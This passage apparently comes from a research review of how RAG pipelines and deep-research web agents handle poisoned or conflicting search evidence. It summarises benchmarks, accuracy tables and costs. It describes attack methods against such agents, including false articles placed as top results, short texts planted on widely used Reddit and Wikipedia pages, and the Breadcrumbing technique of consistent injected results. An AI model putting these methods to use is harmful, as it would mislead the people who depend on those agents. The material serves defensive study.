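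MADAM-RAG's original purpose probably matters more. Wang and colleagues designed it for questions with several valid answers, such as the birth year of Michael Jordan, who may be the basketball player or the professor. Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 such questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. For each question, up to two documents are false and up to two are noise. A response is correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. An aggregator built for this task should list both answers when two agents disagree, which is a mistake when the question has only one right answer, such as an episode count.

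They also used FaithEval, in which documents conflict but only one answer is correct. The table compares one ordinary prompt with debate, in percent correct:

| Generator | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

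Debate improved accuracy a lot on FaithEval but only a little on RAMDocs. With 500 questions, the margin of error for a difference on RAMDocs is between five and six points, and only Qwen's gain is larger than that. Much of the benefit on FaithEval came from the aggregator, which combines the answers. With Llama, the aggregator raised accuracy by 19 points and the extra rounds of discussion raised it by 5.3.

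In another test, each question had two valid answers, each supported by one document, and Wang and colleagues added one to three documents supporting a false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for the ordinary prompt and for AstuteRAG. Debate also became less accurate but remained the most accurate method. The false documents in these tests came from swapping one name or number for another, so none of them argued against the correct answer, as a document claiming to update it would.

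### Agents with poisoned search results

Web agents face a harder version of the problem, because they choose which results to open. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They asked 587 questions about laws, companies and events that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from parametric knowledge. Each search returned ten results, and an agent could take up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. In the poisoned condition, a false article was the top result of the first search.

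| Model | Correct, no poison (%) | Correct, one false article (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

The agents hardly searched more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without the false article and 6.61 with it. One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million, while the false one gave $8.7 million and claimed that the lower figure came from an abandoned draft. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including some with the correct figure, and still answered $8.7 million.

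Shah and Ozgur describe their prompt as free of special instructions for judging sources, but the version they print includes instructions to be sceptical and to compare several sources. The failures therefore occurred despite a mild warning. People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. These figures may somewhat overstate how well people resist the false article, because they answered each question under both conditions and may have remembered their first answer. The models are also no longer current, and GPT-5 has had several successors.

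This result differs greatly from Korn's, even though both studies used a single false text and a model from the GPT-5 family. GPT-5-mini had probably learned many of the Natural Questions answers in training, but no model could have learned the invented ones. Shah and Ozgur's questions also required evidence from several articles, which made them hard even without poisoned text.

They suspect that agents rely too heavily on the top result, but didn't test any other rank. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found that search rank had limited influence and that source authority and presentation mattered more. They tested Gemini Deep Research and two other systems that plan an investigation, search many times and write a report, and they counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion. Models asked to check the false material consistently classified it as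 misleading, yet the research systems could still adopt its conclusion during a long investigation. They did so less often when checks were added before and after the research, but the problem remained, so it may help to check evidence each time it enters the agent's notes.

*SafeSearch* (2025) gives every agent the same unreliable website, at most one per question, so that differences in results reflect the agent. The highest attack success rate across its 300 test cases was 90.5%, according to the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026). *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs a clean and a poisoned version of the web for the same shopping query, and examines how an agent questions a false claim before basing a recommendation on it.

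### Do further searches find corroboration?

Every extra search can return a supporting passage, a poisoned one or neither. If each search returned a poisoned passage with probability e, independently of the others, the exposure after m searches would be

$$E_m = 1-(1-e)^m.$$

With e = 0.3, three searches raise the chance of exposure to an adversarial passage from 30% to 66%. The same formula applies to supporting passages, so further searching favours whichever kind is easier to find.

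Real searches are far from independent. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses logs of more than 14 million search requests. When an agent repeated a query with small changes, about 78% of the results were the same, compared with about 7% when it moved to a new aspect of the topic. In fact-finding sessions, about a third of the moves were repetitions and fewer than 11% broadened the query. An agent that checks the Chicago Fire figure by rewording its question will therefore mostly see the same pages again, including the poisoned one.

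Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents consistently drew on the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages for many common topics. A short text added to one such page could affect the answers to many questions, and simple anomaly detection did not reliably find it.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* describes how repeated searching can either weaken or strengthen an attack called Breadcrumbing. Agents that follow up and cross-check often dilute the influence of a single planted page. But the attack succeeds significantly more often if the attacker can add one entry to the results of every search and keep the entries consistent, because each new search then seems to confirm the last.

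Korn's test doesn't show which of these processes produced the agent's advantage. He measured exposure only for the first search and doesn't report how often later searches found support. The agent typically took less than twice as long to respond as the single pass, so long investigations must have been rare. Some of the advantage may come from the different prompt, or from receiving passages as search results. Testing an agent limited to one search would show how much of the advantage comes from these differences.

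### Cost and delay

| Design | Median time per question | Estimated cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 6.4 s | $0.0004 |
| Agent | 11.0 s | $0.0011 |
| Debate | 336.9 s | $0.0229 |
| Recursive | 79.5 s | $0.0630 |

Korn estimated the costs afterwards because he hadn't logged token counts. The debate system makes about 33 model calls per question, one after another. Running them in parallel would reduce the delay but not the cost. For a million questions, the agent would cost about $1,100 and the recursive system about $63,000.

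Sceptical instructions may work as well as the recursive system with less computation. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, they cut the success rate of claimed updates against GPT-5-mini to 24%, using one retrieval and one model call. That matches the recursive system's rate, although the questions, passages and scoring differed. Korn proposes adding such instructions to all four designs as the next experiment.
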